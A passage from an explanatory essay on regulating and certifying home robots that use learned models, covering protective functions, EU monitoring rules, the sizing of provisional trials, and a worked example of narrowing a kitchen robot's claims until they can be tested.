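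The certificate covers the robot but not its application. A function that measures distance responds the same way to a hand holding out a cup and a hand reaching for a hot pan. It would slow the arm near a one-year-old but still let it hand the child a blueberry, which is a choking hazard. Protective functions therefore work well against collisions, crushing and excessive force, but they don't detect hazards that depend on context. Adding more functions helps only if engineers can express the hazard in terms of something the functions measure, so a robot with 47 functions is not necessarily safer than one with 17.

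### Approving provisionally and monitoring in use

When a maker cannot produce enough evidence before sale, a regulator can allow limited use if the maker reports what happens. US federal rules for cars already depend heavily on monitoring after sale. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the federal regulator investigates defects and oversees recalls.

From January 2027, the EU will require certain autonomous machines to be able to record data about the safety-related decisions of their software-based safety systems. The data must remain available for a year, and authorities can obtain them only through a reasoned request, to check conformity. The records might not include a home robot's decision to heat a metal bowl if that decision came from its cooking model rather than its safety system. The EU has also told the European Commission to reflect the AI Act's articles on monitoring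 after sale and reporting serious incidents in the requirements for machinery with AI due by August 2028.

Provisional approval exposes people to a risk that nobody has yet measured. Suppose a regulator wants evidence that a home robot injures someone less than once in 100,000 hours, which takes 300,000 hours of operation without an injury. Each robot works two hours a day. The last column of the table assumes that the robot injures people at ten times the limit, and that the order to stop comes 30 days after the injury that prompts it.

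| Robots in the trial | Time to reach 300,000 hours | Further injuries during a 30-day delay |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 years | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 5 months | 6 |
| 10,000 | 15 days | 60 |

A small trial harms few people but takes years, and the software will have changed many times by then. A large one gives a result in two weeks but can injure dozens of people before anyone stops it. Shortening the reporting delay reduces this harm in proportion, so cutting it from 30 days to three would reduce 60 injuries to six. A regulator could start with a hundred robots, require reports within a day, and enlarge the trial as injury-free hours accumulate.

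Consent from bystanders is hard to arrange. A family that buys an experimental robot can accept the risk for itself, but a neighbour's child who comes to play has not accepted it, and neither has a pedestrian near a driverless car. Provisional approval is easier to defend when the likely harm is a broken plate than when it is a death, because later improvements cannot compensate the first victims.

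### One attempt to certify the kitchen robot

Suppose a company wants to sell its kitchen robot in the EU. The robot has one arm on a stable wheeled base. The company's first draft of the intended use is "any kitchen task in any home".

The company must first find out which rules apply. ISO 13482 is the relevant robot standard, because the robot works in homes and doesn't need to balance. The Machinery Regulation may not apply, since it excludes household appliances for domestic use if EU rules on low-voltage or radio equipment cover them. If the authorities do treat the robot as machinery, the company cannot complete a risk assessment for "any kitchen task", because no one can list all the hazards. It therefore narrows the intended use to moving bowls of up to 1 kilogram between a counter and a microwave, on dry, level floors, with adults and children present.

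The company includes children in the conditions it claims the robot can handle because they will be there anyway. It also has to consider predictable misuse, such as a customer asking the robot to carry hot oil or a child hanging on its arm. The company's engineers add a force limiter and a runtime monitor that are separate from the learned model.

| Claim | Evidence | Position now |
|---|---|---|
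| The gripper's force stays below 40 newtons | separate limiter, component data, bench tests | supportable |
| The robot stops before touching a person who is standing still and whom it has detected | proof for the monitor, braking tests on dry floors | supportable |
| It misses a person in fewer than 1 in 10,000 encounters | 30,000 representative encounters without a miss | supportable only after a large recording campaign |
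| It drops fewer than 1 bowl in 10,000 | 30,000 representative trials without a drop | not supported by published results for learned policies |
| It never heats metal | a reliable check of everything that enters the microwave | supportable only with extra equipment |
| It handles any food or object safely around any person | tests of contextual hazards that nobody has fully listed | not supportable |
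| It does any kitchen task in any home | all of the above, for every task and home | not supportable |

Narrowing a claim can make it testable, as the metal bowl example shows. The company could supply plastic bowls with electronic tags and program the robot to refuse all others. A tag reader is much easier to check than a model that recognises metal in camera images. But the company can easily predict that a customer might leave a metal spoon in a tagged bowl, so it would also need a metal detector at the microwave door. Each fix removes one contextual hazard and makes the robot a little less general.

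Dropped bowls are a legal problem as well as a statistical one. The Machinery Regulation calls for particular attention to a requirement that no piece held by a machine "shall fall or be ejected". Taken literally, this forbids even one drop. The Regulation accepts that the state of the art may not allow a manufacturer to meet every objective, but the design must then come as close as possible to meeting them. The company could argue that light plastic bowls, a low carrying height and a slow arm make a drop harmless. That argument would fail for boiling soup, so the company would also have to limit the temperature of the food.

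A certifier could now accept the claims about force and stopping for the stated conditions. The company might then ask for provisional approval to place the robot in 100 homes, provided it reports every contact, drop and refusal daily. By the zero-failure rule, a month without failures in 59 randomly chosen homes supports only the claim that at most 5 per cent of homes would have a failure each month. That would be enough to justify a longer trial, but hardly enough to justify general sale.

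Suppose the next software release improves the robot's grasp of wet bowls. The force and stopping claims still hold if the release leaves the limiter, monitor, sensors and brakes unchanged, and if the robot carries its loads in ways the braking tests covered. The company has to reassess the evidence on dropped bowls, even if its engineers changed the model only to reduce drops.
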